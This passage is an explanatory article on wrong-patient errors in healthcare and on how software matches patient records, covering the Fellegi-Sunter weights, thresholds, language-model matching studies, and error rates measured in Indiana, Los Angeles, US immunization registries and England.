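# Patient identity errors and AI agents in healthcare

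## What is a wrong-patient error, and where does it start?

A wrong-patient error is an action, entry or message meant for one patient that reaches another patient or ends up in another patient's record. These errors can happen in any part of healthcare, and their results range from trivial to fatal. One maternity ward gave an infant breast milk from another mother, who carried hepatitis B, and the infant needed treatment. An eye clinic had two cataract patients with the same first name, brought the wrong one into the operating room and implanted the other's lens. In a doctor's office, staff marked the wrong woman as deceased, and the software cancelled all her appointments. Hospitals and clinics reported these cases to ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies patient safety, and the trade journal HealthManagement (2016) printed ECRI's summary.

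Many of these errors can harm two people. A nurse who gives one man's blood-pressure tablets to the man in the next bed exposes the second man to a drug he does not need and leaves the first without one he does need. The doctor's office presumably also had a second wrong record, for a patient who had died but was still listed as alive.

### The records and the software

Nearly all of this passes through the electronic health record (EHR), the software staff use to keep patients' charts, order tests, prescribe and write notes. Each chart has a medical record number (MRN), which identifies the patient only within the organisation that issued it. Patients in England also have an NHS number, which stays the same across the whole health service, but hospitals there still issue their own numbers.

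Programs other than the EHR increasingly need access to the same charts. They usually get it through FHIR, the standard format and interface for reading and writing health records. A scheduling app can use FHIR to fetch a patient's appointments without knowing how a particular hospital's database works.

An AI agent uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to carry out a task in several steps by sending requests, known as tool calls, to other programs. To book a follow-up visit, an agent might make one tool call to look up the caller, another to list the free slots and a third to save the booking. Any call that reads or changes a chart has to specify whose chart it is, so an agent that picks the wrong patient at the start can do every later step correctly and still book the visit for someone else.

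### Matching, selection and verification

A wrong-patient error can start with a mix-up in the record itself, in the choice of record, or in the identity of the person in the bed or on the phone. In *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) tie these roughly to registration, ordering and the bedside.

Matching means deciding whether two records describe the same person. It fails when software or staff join two people's records, or fail to link records that belong to one person. *Local integrated investigation pilot 1*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), traces one such failure. In April 2021 a 75-year-old woman needed an ambulance, and her granddaughter made the call because the woman spoke no English. The granddaughter gave two of her grandmother's three names and her date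 of birth. The call handler searched the national database, found a different woman with the same first two names and date of birth but another address, and confirmed the match. The other woman's details went to the ambulance crew's tablet, then to the hospital's reception software, then onto the patient's wristband, which showed the patient's own incomplete name with the other woman's hospital number and NHS number. A doctor wrote the other woman's diabetes and old hip fracture into the patient's notes.

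The error continued after people noticed signs of it. On day five the granddaughter spotted the wrong address. A nurse corrected it on paper and left a note for the clerk, but nobody changed the computer record. On day seven a pharmacy technician routinely compared the patient's hospital prescriptions with what was meant to be her family doctor's list, but was the stranger's. The two disagreed, so the technician told a doctor, who changed the prescriptions to match the list. The check made the error worse because it relied on the wrong record. The patient refused the new tablets (nobody established why), and the next day a pharmacist noticed an inhaler by her bed that was not on the chart and worked out what had happened.

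In a selection error, someone opens the wrong patient's chart, though both charts may be accurate. During one cardiac arrest, the care team opened another patient's record, found a do-not-resuscitate order in it and let their own patient die. Weatherford and colleagues describe less dramatic errors, such as a clinician picking the neighbouring name from a list, or handling an interruption and then placing an order in whichever chart is still on the screen. Newborns are easily confused with their mothers because hospitals often file them under the mother's name. In one case, a clinician ordered psychotropic drugs for a baby after mistaking the baby's entry, "MC Jane Doe" (MC for "male child"), for the mother's.

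Verification is the check that the person present is the person the chart describes. In one ECRI case, a nursing-home resident had an appointment for a scan at an affiliated hospital. The order and the chart were correct, but the staff who came to collect the resident took someone with a similar name, and the hospital scanned that person instead. In another case, staff sedated and intubated the wrong patient for an MRI before anyone noticed.

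The three types overlap somewhat. In the English ambulance case, a person pressed the button to accept the match, so the error was partly one of selection. Distinguishing the types is still useful because a safeguard against one can be useless against another. A photograph on the ordering screen may alert a doctor who has opened the wrong chart, but it can't reveal that a chart lists somebody else's allergies. A wristband scan links a patient to a record, but the 75-year-old's wristband carried the stranger's number, so scanning it would have confirmed the mistake.

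### Duplicates and overlays

Matching failures leave two kinds of damage behind. The US federal office for health information technology, in ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025), defines a duplicate record as a redundant one that exists because the same person has received two or more MRNs. An overlay arises when staff register, admit or document one patient in another patient's record, so that a single chart holds information about two people. (ONC also uses "overlap" for a person with different identifiers at different sites of one enterprise, usually after hospitals merge.)

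Small differences in how a name or birth date is recorded can create a duplicate chart. In an alert to hospital risk managers, William Marella of ECRI pointed out that some registration systems might treat Mary Ellen Smith, Mary E. Smith and Mary-Ellen Smith as three patients (ECRI, 2016). HSIB's *Local integrated investigation pilot 2* follows "Mrs E", a 93-year-old woman with dementia who fell in her nursing home. An old admission form there had the wrong birth month, and the ambulance call handler took down that date and also got two letters of her surname wrong. The emergency department searched for her and found no record, so staff created a new chart with a new number. She went home, fell again the next day, and came back with a broken hip. Staff booked her into the new chart, and surgeons operated while her history was still under the old number. The pathology laboratory raised the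 alarm because its system flagged a patient without an NHS number. The hospital gathered her past notes and merged the two charts only after the operation. The ambulance crew had the nursing home's paperwork, with her correct name, birth date and NHS number, on the first trip.

A duplicate record does harm by hiding information. If Mrs E's old chart had listed a penicillin allergy, a doctor reading the new one would have seen an empty allergy list, which looks the same as the list of a person with no allergies. The Pew Charitable Trusts use the same example, an allergy that appears in one record but not the other, to explain why matching records matters for safety.

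An overlay shows the reader false information, such as a drug the patient does not take, a disease the patient never had, or conceivably a wrong blood group. Usually the other patient's chart is also missing whatever staff wrote in the wrong one, so both patients are at risk. Overlays are also harder to repair than duplicates. Staff can merge two charts that belong to one person, but with an overlay someone has to work out whom each entry belongs to. A hospital that merges suspected duplicates too readily will create overlays, and all matching software involves this trade-off between leaving duplicates and creating overlays.

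### The two-identifier rule

The standard bedside safeguard is to check two identifiers. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which apply to the US hospitals it accredits, call for at least two whenever staff provide care. These can be a medical record number, a telephone number or another detail specific to the person, but not a room number, because patients move. In practice, a nurse asks for a name and date of birth and compares the answers with the wristband or the order. ECRI advises saying "Tell me your name" instead of "Are you Mr. X?", since a drowsy or confused patient may say yes to the wrong name.

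Staff do not always follow the rule. Kulju, Morrish and King (2022), in *Patient misidentification events in the Veterans Health Administration*, found that the absence of two identifiers was the most common explanation for mix-ups in the US veterans' health system. Mix-ups can also happen when staff follow it. The two women in the ambulance case had the same date of birth, and the patient was using two names that both women had. HSIB noted that some communities record 1 January as the birthday of anyone whose exact date of birth is unknown, and that people of South Asian origin may use their first names and surnames interchangeably. Name plus birth date is a much weaker test for these patients than for others. The rule also works only if at least one side of the comparison is independent of the error. Mrs E could not reliably contradict her wristband, and the hospital had printed the wristband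 from the faulty chart.

### ECRI's 2016 review

ECRI's review remains one of the largest collections of these errors. ECRI runs a patient safety organisation, to which US providers can report mistakes under a federal law that shields them from liability for sharing. Its analysts searched its database by keyword for identification events between January 2013 and August 2015, and asked member organisations to send in at least 10 each during six weeks in the summer of 2015. This produced 10,915 reports. The analysts read and classified each one, excluded 3,302 that were not wrong-patient events, and kept 7,613 from 181 organisations. Some events involved more than one failure, so there were 7,740 failures in total.

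Of those failures, 72.3% happened during the clinical encounter, which covers diagnosis, treatment and monitoring. Another 12.6%, which ECRI rounds to 13%, happened at intake, when staff register and schedule patients. Very few came to light after the visit. Tests and scans accounted for 36.5% of failures and treatment for 22.1%. About 15% involved physically identifying the patient: a missing wristband, wrong details on the wristband, or no check at all.

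ECRI sorted failures by where they occurred, which is not always where they began, so the 13% is not the share of errors that come from bad matching. A clerk who admits a patient under someone else's existing chart may have picked the wrong line on a screen. A duplicate chart created at the front desk may do no visible harm until a doctor prescribes from it days later, when it could look like a treatment error.

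Reporters gave a harm score for only 1,752 of the 7,613 events. In 1,601 of those (91.4%), someone caught the error before it did any harm, which leaves 151 harmful events. ECRI (2016) said in its press release for the review that about 9% of events led to harm, but that figure applies only to the scored events. Nobody knows how the other 5,861 turned out. Two patients died, and in both cases the error was in the documents, not at the bedside. One was the cardiac arrest patient, and the other went into surgery based on someone else's cardiac clearance.

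Results differ in other collections of reports. In *Health Information Technology–Related Wrong-Patient Errors*, Kim, Howe and colleagues (2020) reviewed 1,189 reports involving health software and found that 24.4% of the errors reached the patient and 41.9% began when a clinician was ordering or prescribing. In England, 166 NHS trusts told the magazine HSJ that they had recorded 58,537 misidentification cases between 2019 and 2023, of which 4,713 involved some harm. England has no official definition of misidentification, so each trust used its own.

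None of these totals can give an error rate. PSNet's *Reporting Patient Safety Events* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains that a rate needs both the number of errors and the number of occasions on which one could have happened, and that voluntary reports include only some of the errors and don't count the occasions. The reports are not a representative sample either. Physicians rarely file them, and in ECRI's case a request for ten examples probably brought in whatever ten came to mind. Even when the number of occasions is known, a rate is unreliable if the errors are poorly counted. The ambulance service that took the 75-year-old to hospital estimated three or four misidentifications a month among 75,000 to 80,000 contacts, roughly one in 20,000, but its regular audits of calls had no question about patient identification.

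Voluntary reporting probably undercounts wrong-patient orders by a very large margin. The National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2723* cites a 2003 analysis in which 120 hospitals with electronic ordering voluntarily reported a mean of nine such orders each over seven months. One New York medical centre instead automatically counted orders that a clinician cancelled and promptly re-entered for a different patient, and found 5,246 in a year. That annual rate is hundreds of times higher, though the two counts do not measure quite the same thing, because clinicians corrected most of the New York errors within minutes and would never have thought to report them.

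AI agents now work with these charts too. A hospital that gives an agent access to its records has to ask which of the three sources of error the agent removes, which it inherits and which it adds.

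## How does software decide that two records belong to the same person?

Software has usually decided which records belong in a chart before a clinician or an AI agent opens it. This matching runs when a receptionist registers a patient, when two hospitals exchange records, and when an agent looks up a caller through FHIR's match operation. Matching would be easy if everyone had one number that every hospital recorded correctly. England's NHS number comes close, although many older records lack it. The United States has no such number, and Congress has long barred federal funding for one, so American software mostly compares names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers.

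People change these details, clerks mistype them, and relatives share them. The software can therefore treat two people's records as one person's (a false match) or leave one person's records unconnected (a missed match).

### Cleaning and blocking

*Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching* (Grannis, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps of a typical matching system and tests it on 47 million registration records from the Indiana Network for Patient Care, which pools records from more than 100 sources. The software first puts every field into a common format, so that "Male" becomes "M" and "AVENUE" becomes "AVE". It also removes placeholder values, such as the name "BABY BOY" or a social security number of all nines. Otherwise, all unnamed newborn boys would share a first name.

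Birth dates can also be unreliable. In *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (2017), Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues studied English hospital records using only patients born on the 13th or 28th of a month. They chose these days because clerks who don't know a birthday often enter the 1st or the 15th, and nobody can mistake a 13 or a 28 for a month.

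Next the software has to choose which records to compare at all. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), pointed out that two files of 100,000 records each produce 10 billion pairs, more than anyone could afford to compare on the computers of the day. The Indiana records would produce about 1.1 quadrillion. The usual answer is blocking, which means comparing only pairs that already agree on something. Grannis and colleagues kept any pair that shared one of the following:

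- a social security number
- a first name and phone number
- a surname and birth date
- a birth date and ZIP code
- a full name and birth year

That left 324 million pairs, fewer than one in three million of the possible ones.

Blocking can only add to the missed matches, because the software never compares a pair of records that falls outside every block. Designers therefore use several overlapping blocks, so that if a typing error in the surname removes a pair from one block, the phone number may put it in another. Some pairs still fall outside every block. Grannis and colleagues chose their blocks separately from the two matching algorithms they were testing, and those algorithms found another 6.5 million pairs outside the blocks, 93% of which were declared a match by at least one algorithm.

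The software then compares each remaining pair field by field. Most systems look for near matches as well as identical values. Soundex, for example, gives similar-sounding surnames such as Brown and Braun the same code. Other comparisons look for swapped characters or use a list of nicknames so that Liz and Elizabeth count as a partial match.

### Exact rules

The simplest way to judge a pair is to require certain fields to agree, which statisticians call deterministic matching. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the rules that England's health service used to link hospital admissions for statistics and research. The rules ran in this order:

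1. Link two records if the NHS number and sex agree exactly and the birth date agrees at least partly.
2. Otherwise, link them if sex, postcode and the hospital's own patient number agree exactly and the birth date agrees at least partly.
3. Otherwise, link them if birth date, sex and postcode agree exactly, but only when the NHS number is missing and so is either the hospital or its patient number.

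Anyone can follow such rules and see why two records did or did not link. But the rules miss matches that depend on a combination of fields the designers left out. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues found 1,809 links that the rules had missed because the postcode was blank, although sex, birth date and hospital number agreed. They found another 3,642 where the NHS number was missing and the hospital numbers differed, but sex, birth date and postcode agreed. The rules could also link the wrong people. For example, same-sex twins at one address would satisfy the last rule if their records lacked the numbers that tell them apart.

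Each field added to an exact rule is another chance for a true match to fail. In *Linking Electronic Health Records for Multiple Sclerosis Research*, which used records without names, exact rules could link between 46.6% and 86.6% of 2,247 patients, depending on how many fields had to agree.

Another problem with simple exact matching, according to the Statistical Society of Canada, is that it counts identifiers without weighing them. If one record agrees with two others on three fields each, the software cannot break the tie, even when one set of fields is much stronger evidence of a match. Agreement on sex, for example, is very weak evidence compared with agreement on an NHS number.

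### The Fellegi-Sunter method

Fellegi and Sunter, who worked at Canada's national statistics bureau, built on earlier work by Howard Newcombe to turn this idea into a formal method. In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories*, Barboi (2026) describes it as still one of the most widely used probabilistic methods in US healthcare.

The method uses two numbers for each field. The m probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people move and marry, and clerks make mistakes. The u probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, usually by coincidence. Two random people have the same sex about half the time, so u for sex is about 0.5.

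The evidence from a field depends on the ratio between these numbers:

- if the field agrees, its weight is log2(m/u)
- if the field disagrees, its weight is log2((1−m)/(1−u))

The weights are in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the records match. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues used an m of 0.9 for both sex and NHS number, but a u of 0.5 for sex and 0.00001 for NHS number. Agreement on sex therefore adds less than one bit, while agreement on NHS number adds about 16.5. Their m for postcode was only 0.68 because families move, so a different postcode subtracts just 1.6 bits.

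The software adds up the weights for all the fields. A match on a rare value can add more weight than a match on a common one, because two strangers are less likely to share an unusual surname than to both be called Smith. In the original method, a missing field doesn't change the total. Barboi used a modern version that also ignores missing fields instead of counting them as disagreements, which is safe only if the gaps don't depend on what the missing values would have been.

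Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. The software links two records if their score is above the upper threshold and keeps them apart if it is below the lower one. Pairs in between are "possible links", which a person has to examine. They proved that this rule leaves the fewest pairs undecided for any rates of false and missed matches a user will accept. That mattered to them because checking pairs by hand was expensive.

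Users rarely know m and u in advance. Fellegi and Sunter suggested working them out from known name frequencies and error rates, or estimating them from the files themselves. Two popular programs, fastLink and Splink, take the second approach with a procedure called expectation-maximisation, according to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026). Without needing any labelled pairs, the program starts with a rough guess at m and u, uses it to estimate how likely each pair is to be a match, recalculates m and u from those estimates, and repeats until the values barely change.

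### A worked example with twins

Adding the weights is valid only if the fields are independent, both among matching pairs and among non-matching pairs. For example, an error in someone's name must be unrelated to an error in their address, and strangers who share a surname must be no more likely than other strangers to share a phone number.

This example uses made-up values for m and u. A clinic compares a woman's new registration with two existing records. One is her own, from before she changed her phone number. The other belongs to her twin sister, who has a different first name but the same phone number, because the clinic has the family's landline for both of them.

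| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees | Same woman, new phone | Twin sister, shared phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 | +6.5 | +6.5 |
| First name | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 0.0001 | +13.2 | −4.3 | +13.2 | +13.2 |
| Phone | 0.60 | 0.0001 | +12.6 | −1.3 | −1.3 | +12.6 |
| **Total** | | | | | **24.9** | **28.9** |

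(Rounding accounts for the small discrepancy in the last column.)

The wrong pair, the woman and her sister's record, scores higher. Turning a score into a probability also requires the odds of a match before the comparison. If one record in a million is the right one, those odds are about a million to one against, or −19.9 bits. Adding this to each score leaves the woman's own record with about 4.9 bits, which is odds of 31 to 1 in favor, or roughly 97%. Her sister's record has 9 bits, or roughly 99.8%. Any threshold low enough to link the woman to her own record would also link her to her sister's.

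One reason is that the software treats a completely different first name like a misspelt one. An m of 0.90 implies that one true match in ten will disagree on first name, so a disagreement lowers the match score by only 3.3 bits.

The larger problem is that the software treats the fields as independent. Under these values of u, about one in 10 billion pairs of strangers should share a surname, birth date and phone number but not a first name. A million people make about 500 billion pairs, so the whole database should contain around 50 such pairs. But if 3% of those people are twins who share a surname and phone number, there would be about 15,000, or 300 times as many. If the software took this into account, its estimate of 99.8% would fall to about 63%, and the pair would go to a person for checking.

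Fellegi and Sunter knew that real fields would not be fully independent, but they believed their method would still work well if the files contained enough identifying information. Later work described in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) broadly supports this. Models that allow for dependence between fields gave more accurate matches when the fields were poor at telling people apart, and made little difference when they were good at it. Fields that work well for almost everyone else in a database are still poor at telling apart twins, or a parent and child with the same name.

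Designers therefore add special rules. The system that Grannis and colleagues describe raises or lowers a pair's score when the pattern suggests twins or a parent and child. It also gives more credit for a known nickname than for a possible typing error. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues sometimes matched records with different NHS numbers, since a number can be wrong, but never when either record showed a multiple birth.

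Care Everywhere, the matching module in the widely used Epic records software, adds up weights for 12 identifiers and links records only when exactly one candidate passes the threshold. If a woman and her twin both pass, it makes no link, which misses a match but is much safer than picking the higher score. Bell, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system*, compared Care Everywhere with a commercial rival at two Los Angeles health systems and still found twins among the false matches.

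### Matching against outside data

Sometimes two records don't contain enough information to connect them. If a woman marries, takes a new surname and moves house, her old and new records may share little besides her first name and birth date. Referential matching tries to connect such records using information from other sources.

The system that Grannis and colleagues tested uses a reference file meant to cover every adult in the United States. The vendor builds it from government records and credit header data, the identifying details that credit agencies hold alongside a person's borrowing history. The software compares each patient record with this file using probabilistic matching. If the file lists both of the woman's surnames and both addresses under one identity, the software can link her hospital records to that identity, and so to each other. The file can also help the software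 distinguish people, for example by showing that a father and son with the same name are two adults with different histories. If patient records have no counterpart in the file, the software can still match them by comparing them directly with each other.

Grannis and colleagues found that this method caught far more true matches than a conventional probabilistic algorithm, with no loss of precision. But it depends on people having records outside healthcare. A file of adults contains nothing about newborns, and probably little about people who recently arrived in the country or have never borrowed money.

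### Learned matching and language models

Another approach is to let a program learn from examples how much each kind of agreement should count. Datavant's commercial system, which Bell and colleagues studied, uses XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. To hide patients' identities, each hospital turns combinations of fields, such as surname, first initial, sex and birth date, into scrambled codes that nobody can turn back into the original details. Datavant compares the codes and gives each pair of records a score from 0 to 100.

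Researchers have also tried language models. Beheshti, Gondara and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage*, used data from the Missouri Cancer Registry, which has to link incoming pathology reports to patients already in its records. Conventional probabilistic software picked out 52,917 candidate pairs from 2021, and human annotators judged 2,356 of them to be matches. The researchers trained several models on labelled pairs from 2022, then used them to classify the 2021 pairs.

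The best model, a version of Mistral-7B trained on the registry's own data, made no false matches and missed six true ones, while the probabilistic baseline made 17 errors. Without that training, the same model declared 2,450 false matches, more than the number of real matches in the test. A larger Mistral model without the training made no false matches and missed 55 true ones. A reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought, took about 26 hours to judge 2,736 pairs. A non-reasoning model of the same size took half an hour and made about half as many errors.

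The gap between six errors and 17 is small, and it comes from one registry. The language models also judged only pairs that the older software had proposed, so they could not recover matches it had missed. However, these are small open models from 2024 and early 2025, and the results for untrained models in particular are probably out of date.

The Missouri team also used a language model for blocking. The model converted each record into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar records ended up close together. This cut the candidates from 52,917 to 4,250 but lost three true matches. The team's paper, *Leveraging Language Models for Automated Patient Record Linkage* (2025), concludes that rules combined with probabilistic scores were still more accurate and efficient for this step.

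*Linking patient records at scale* (Cao, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Truveta, a health data company, already runs on more than 200 million records. The system groups records by their embeddings, but exact rules can overrule the result when a record contains a high-quality identifier. *EnsembleLink* (Dasanaike, 2026) presents a method with no training step. Its reported accuracy is as good as or better than that of methods that need many labelled examples, but the tests covered person names, city names, organisations and political parties, not patient records.

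### Manual review

Whatever method produces the score, some pairs score too high to rule out but too low to accept as a match. People reviewing these pairs can catch things that software may miss. *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* gives the example of a reviewer who knows that Beth is short for Elizabeth, or who sees that 31 December 1999 and 1 January 2000 are a day apart even though the day, month and year all differ.

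Reviewers do not always agree, however. In *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets*, two trained reviewers in Indiana judged each pair of records on a screen that marked which fields agreed, disagreed or were missing. A third reviewer settled any disagreement. The first two disagreed on 1.8% to 13.6% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The rate was highest for the national death file, which had the fewest fields to compare. One reviewer disagreed with colleagues on 59% of pairs in that file, possibly because of clicking the wrong button.

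The researchers could take this care because they were building a test set of about 15,000 pairs from each dataset. In daily operation the queue may be far longer. In *Cautious Optimism Building* (2025), a study of interviews with 27 executives of US health information exchanges, one executive described opening the queue to find 92,000 matches waiting and called the work "a Sisyphean effort". An organisation that can't keep up has to narrow the middle band and let the software decide more of the doubtful cases.

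### Where to set the threshold

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Bell and colleagues ran the Datavant system at the three settings the company recommends. They used a sample they had checked by hand to estimate positive predictive value (PPV), the share of declared matches that are correct. They also measured sensitivity, the share of true matches that the system finds.

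| Score needed for a match | Matches declared | Estimated false matches | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 76,418 | 0 | 100% | 30.6% |
| 95 | 231,472 | 1,358 | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| 90 | 244,852 | 3,161 | 98.7% | 96.8% |

The sensitivity figures are probably a little high, since the researchers could count only the matches that Datavant or Care Everywhere had found.

The overall PPV hardly changes as the threshold drops, even though the added matches quickly become less accurate. Lowering the threshold from 98 to 95 adds about 155,000 matches, of which fewer than 1% are false. Lowering it from 95 to 90 adds only about 13,400, and roughly one in seven of those is false. Anyone choosing a threshold should therefore check the pairs it would add as well as the overall PPV.

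The choice of threshold matters more when the data are poor. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues added a probabilistic step to England's exact rules and tested several thresholds. For records from 1998 to 2003, nearly half of which had no NHS number, lowering the threshold from 30 to 10 cut missed matches from 6.8% to 2.3% but raised false matches from 2.5% to 3.7%. For records from 2010 to 2015, when almost all had one, the same change cut missed matches from 0.2% to 0.1% and left false matches at 0.4%.

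The right match threshold also depends on the losses that each kind of error causes, and Fellegi and Sunter suggested choosing thresholds on that basis. A hospital that wrongly merges two patients' charts creates an overlay, which is much harder to repair than the duplicate left by a missed match. Researchers who interviewed exchange executives call a false merge a "catastrophic threat".

In research, a few false matches among thousands of patients may only add noise to an average, while missed matches can bias it. Under England's exact rules, 18.4% of children and young people appeared to be readmitted to hospital within a year, compared with 18.7% in the reference data, because some second admissions looked like a different patient's first. Bell and colleagues suggest a loose threshold for finding possible recruits to a clinical trial, since staff will check each person anyway, and a stricter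 one for epidemiological studies that combine patients' records.

Suppose a hospital considers a false merge 100 times as bad as a duplicate chart. It should merge two records only when the odds of a match are better than 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%. In the example above, this sensible policy would still leave the woman with two charts and merge her with her twin. A strict threshold prevents merges of pairs that the software scores as doubtful, but not of pairs that it wrongly scores as near certain, so the special rules for families matter even in a cautious system.

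A hospital can also link two records without merging them. Care Everywhere retrieves and displays information from another hospital's chart, while each hospital keeps its own record. If the link is wrong, the clinician still sees another patient's history, but staff can fix the error by breaking the link, unless someone has already copied the other patient's details into the chart.

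## How often does record matching go wrong, and for which patients?

Researchers have tested matching software on real patient records in only a few places, and Grannis and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the accuracy of the algorithms used across American healthcare was largely unknown. The tests also count different things (pairs of records, links between two hospitals, or admissions), so their percentages can't be compared directly.

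### The Indiana test

Grannis and colleagues compared the probabilistic and referential algorithms on the 47 million Indiana registrations by checking their results against reviewers' judgments of whether two records belonged to the same patient. The reviewers judged by hand 15,000 of the 324 million pairs that shared a block and 15,000 of the 6.5 million that did not.

| | Probabilistic | Referential |
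|---|---|---|
| People identified | 20.7 million | 15.1 million |
| Pairs declared a match | 108.3 million | 159 million |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Sensitivity | 63.7% | 93.5% |
| Implied false pairs | about 54,000 | about 64,000 |
| Implied missed pairs | about 62 million | about 11 million |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. Even with a PPV of 99.95%, about 54,000 of the 108.3 million pairs join two different people.

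That estimate is very uncertain. The confidence interval for the PPV runs from 99.90% to 100%, so the count could be anywhere from close to zero to 108,000. Almost all the declared pairs came from inside the blocks, where the reviewers found two false pairs among the 5,011 that the probabilistic algorithm had matched. One more false pair in the sample would have raised the estimate by about 21,000.

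The number of false pairs also can't be converted directly into a number of affected patients, because a group of n records contains n(n−1)/2 pairs. Wrongly joining two people who have one record each creates one false pair, while joining two people who have five records each creates 25. The largest group that the probabilistic algorithm assigned to one person had 179 records, which makes 15,931 pairs. The 54,000 false pairs could therefore affect tens of thousands of patients or far fewer.

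The same goes for missed matches. If a woman has ten records and the software leaves one out, it misses nine of her 45 pairs, or 20%, although her doctor can still see nine of the ten records. So a sensitivity of 63.7% doesn't mean that a third of patients have broken histories. The number of people identified is probably a better guide. The two algorithms had almost the same PPV, so most of the 5.6 million extra "people" in the probabilistic results are presumably duplicates.

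Some features of the study favored the referential algorithm. The reviewers saw the outside reference data when they judged each pair, so the standard of truth drew on information that only that algorithm had. The California HealthCare Foundation, which paid for the study, holds a minority stake in Verato, which sells referential matching. Users of the probabilistic algorithm normally adapt it to their data, but the team did not adapt it to the Indiana data. These features seem unlikely to explain a gap of 30 percentage points, but 63.7% is the result for one untuned product, not for probabilistic matching in general.

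### Links between two Los Angeles hospitals

Epic's Care Everywhere did better on false matches in a smaller test, reported in the 2020 paper *Accuracy of an Electronic Health Record Patient Linkage Module*. From November 2016 to April 2017, on the evening before each appointment at Cedars-Sinai, the software automatically searched for a matching patient in the system at UCLA, less than five miles away. It searched for 181,567 patients and linked 22,923 of them.

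To look for false matches, the researchers checked by hand every link where the first name, birth date or last four digits of the social security number differed. They concluded that all 256 of these links were probably correct, though one remained doubtful. Finding no errors in 22,923 links is good evidence that errors were rare, but a true error rate of up to about one in 7,600 would also fit the result.

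Missed matches were more common than the paper's headline suggests. The researchers searched the 158,644 unlinked patients again, using email addresses, phone numbers and a combination of first name, birth date and ZIP code. They reviewed 623 likely matches and estimated that the software had missed 4,712 in all. The abstract reports this as a false-negative rate of 2.97%, which is 4,712 divided by all the unlinked patients. But most of those patients had probably never been to UCLA, so the software had nothing to find. Among the 27,635 patients who did have records at both hospitals, it missed 17%. The paper gives the corresponding sensitivity, 82.9%, further down. (Its conclusion also states a PPV of 97.1%, which contradicts the 100% in its results and looks like a mix-up with the negative predictive value of 97.0%.)

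Surname changes, often after a woman married or divorced, accounted for 44% of the missed matches. Both hospitals used Epic's default settings, which other organisations can change. The data are almost ten years old.

### US immunization registries

More recent results come from the registries that US states, territories and some cities use to combine vaccination records. The American Immunization Registry Association (AIRA) tests them every quarter. It sends a registry two messages about the same test patient, one reporting a hepatitis A dose and the other a hepatitis B dose, with one patient detail changed between them, such as the spelling of the first name. The registry should put both doses in one record. AIRA then searches for the patient using each version of the details.

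In the first quarter of 2026, the 57 registries that AIRA could test met 96.12% of the measures for combining records and 94.76% of those for finding them, according to the *Patient Matching Single Organization Assessment Report* (2026). Results had barely changed in a year. Changes to the birth date caused failures most often. Eight registries failed to combine the two records, and 12 failed the search. Changes of address, phone number or email almost never caused a failure.

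These scores probably overstate how well the registries match records. Both messages come from the same organisation and carry the same medical record number, so a registry can match on that number alone. The two records in every test pair also belong to the same person, so a registry that merged records too readily would score well, while one that never combined records with different birth dates would lose points. AIRA says the results can't be used to calculate sensitivity. It has since added a test with several sending organisations, which removes the shared number, and reports those results separately.

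### England, where patients have a national number

Even with a national patient number, record matching makes some errors. Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues (2015), in *Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data*, applied England's exact rules for matching records to 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care units in England, Scotland and Wales between 2004 and 2014. The units' audit network had already worked out, partly by hand, which admissions belonged to the same child. The rules made 176 false matches among 77,810 admissions that should have stayed separate (0.2%) and missed 3,609 of 88,596 true matches (4.1%).

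The NHS number was missing in 131 of the 176 false matches. In another 38 the numbers agreed, so two children's records apparently had the same number. A national number helps prevent false matches only if staff record it correctly.

The 4.1% figure is old. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues (2017) studied records of people up to age 23 and found that the same rules missed 8.6% of matches in 1998–2003 and 0.4% in 2010–2015. England began to allocate NHS numbers at birth in 2005, and among children under four the share of records without a number fell from 61.2% to 0.7% between those periods. The 0.4% figure is favorable because the researchers chose patients whose birth dates were likely to be reliable and did not include emergency department records.

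In 2021 England's national data agency, NHS Digital, also replaced its matching rules for hospital data with a system that compares each record with a master list of NHS patients. Stone and Harron (2023), in *Which people are most affected by changes to data linkage methodology?*, compared the two methods on 88 million hospital records from 2019. The new method split 1.1% of the old identities that had more than one record, which suggests false matches under the old rules. Of the new identities with more than one record, 3.7% combined two or more old ones, which suggests missed matches. Nobody checked these cases against known patient identities, so some of the changes could be new errors.

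There is also no published error rate for the new system. NHS England's *The Person_ID Handbook* acknowledges that it can make both false and missed matches, but gives no rates for either. *Linking primary care data from Clinical Practice Research Datalink to secondary care* (Chan, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one database of family doctors' records, the share of eligible patients with linked hospital data rose from 75.7% to 81.0%. The share rose mainly because a new definition of "eligible" left out about 486,000 patients. The number with hospital data rose only from 6.38 million to 6.43 million. The paper presents the new definition as a better denominator, which it may well be, but the higher share is weak evidence of how accurate the links are.

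NHS England staff are building a probabilistic system. In *Probabilistic Linkage Pipeline Improving Linkage Quality and Explainability in Healthcare*, Laidler, Imaz Blanco and Balasubramanian describe the industry's current rule-based methods as opaque to users and often less accurate than they could be.

### Which patients the errors affect

Averages hide large differences between patients. The 2017 English study gives the share of true matches that the exact rules missed in each group:

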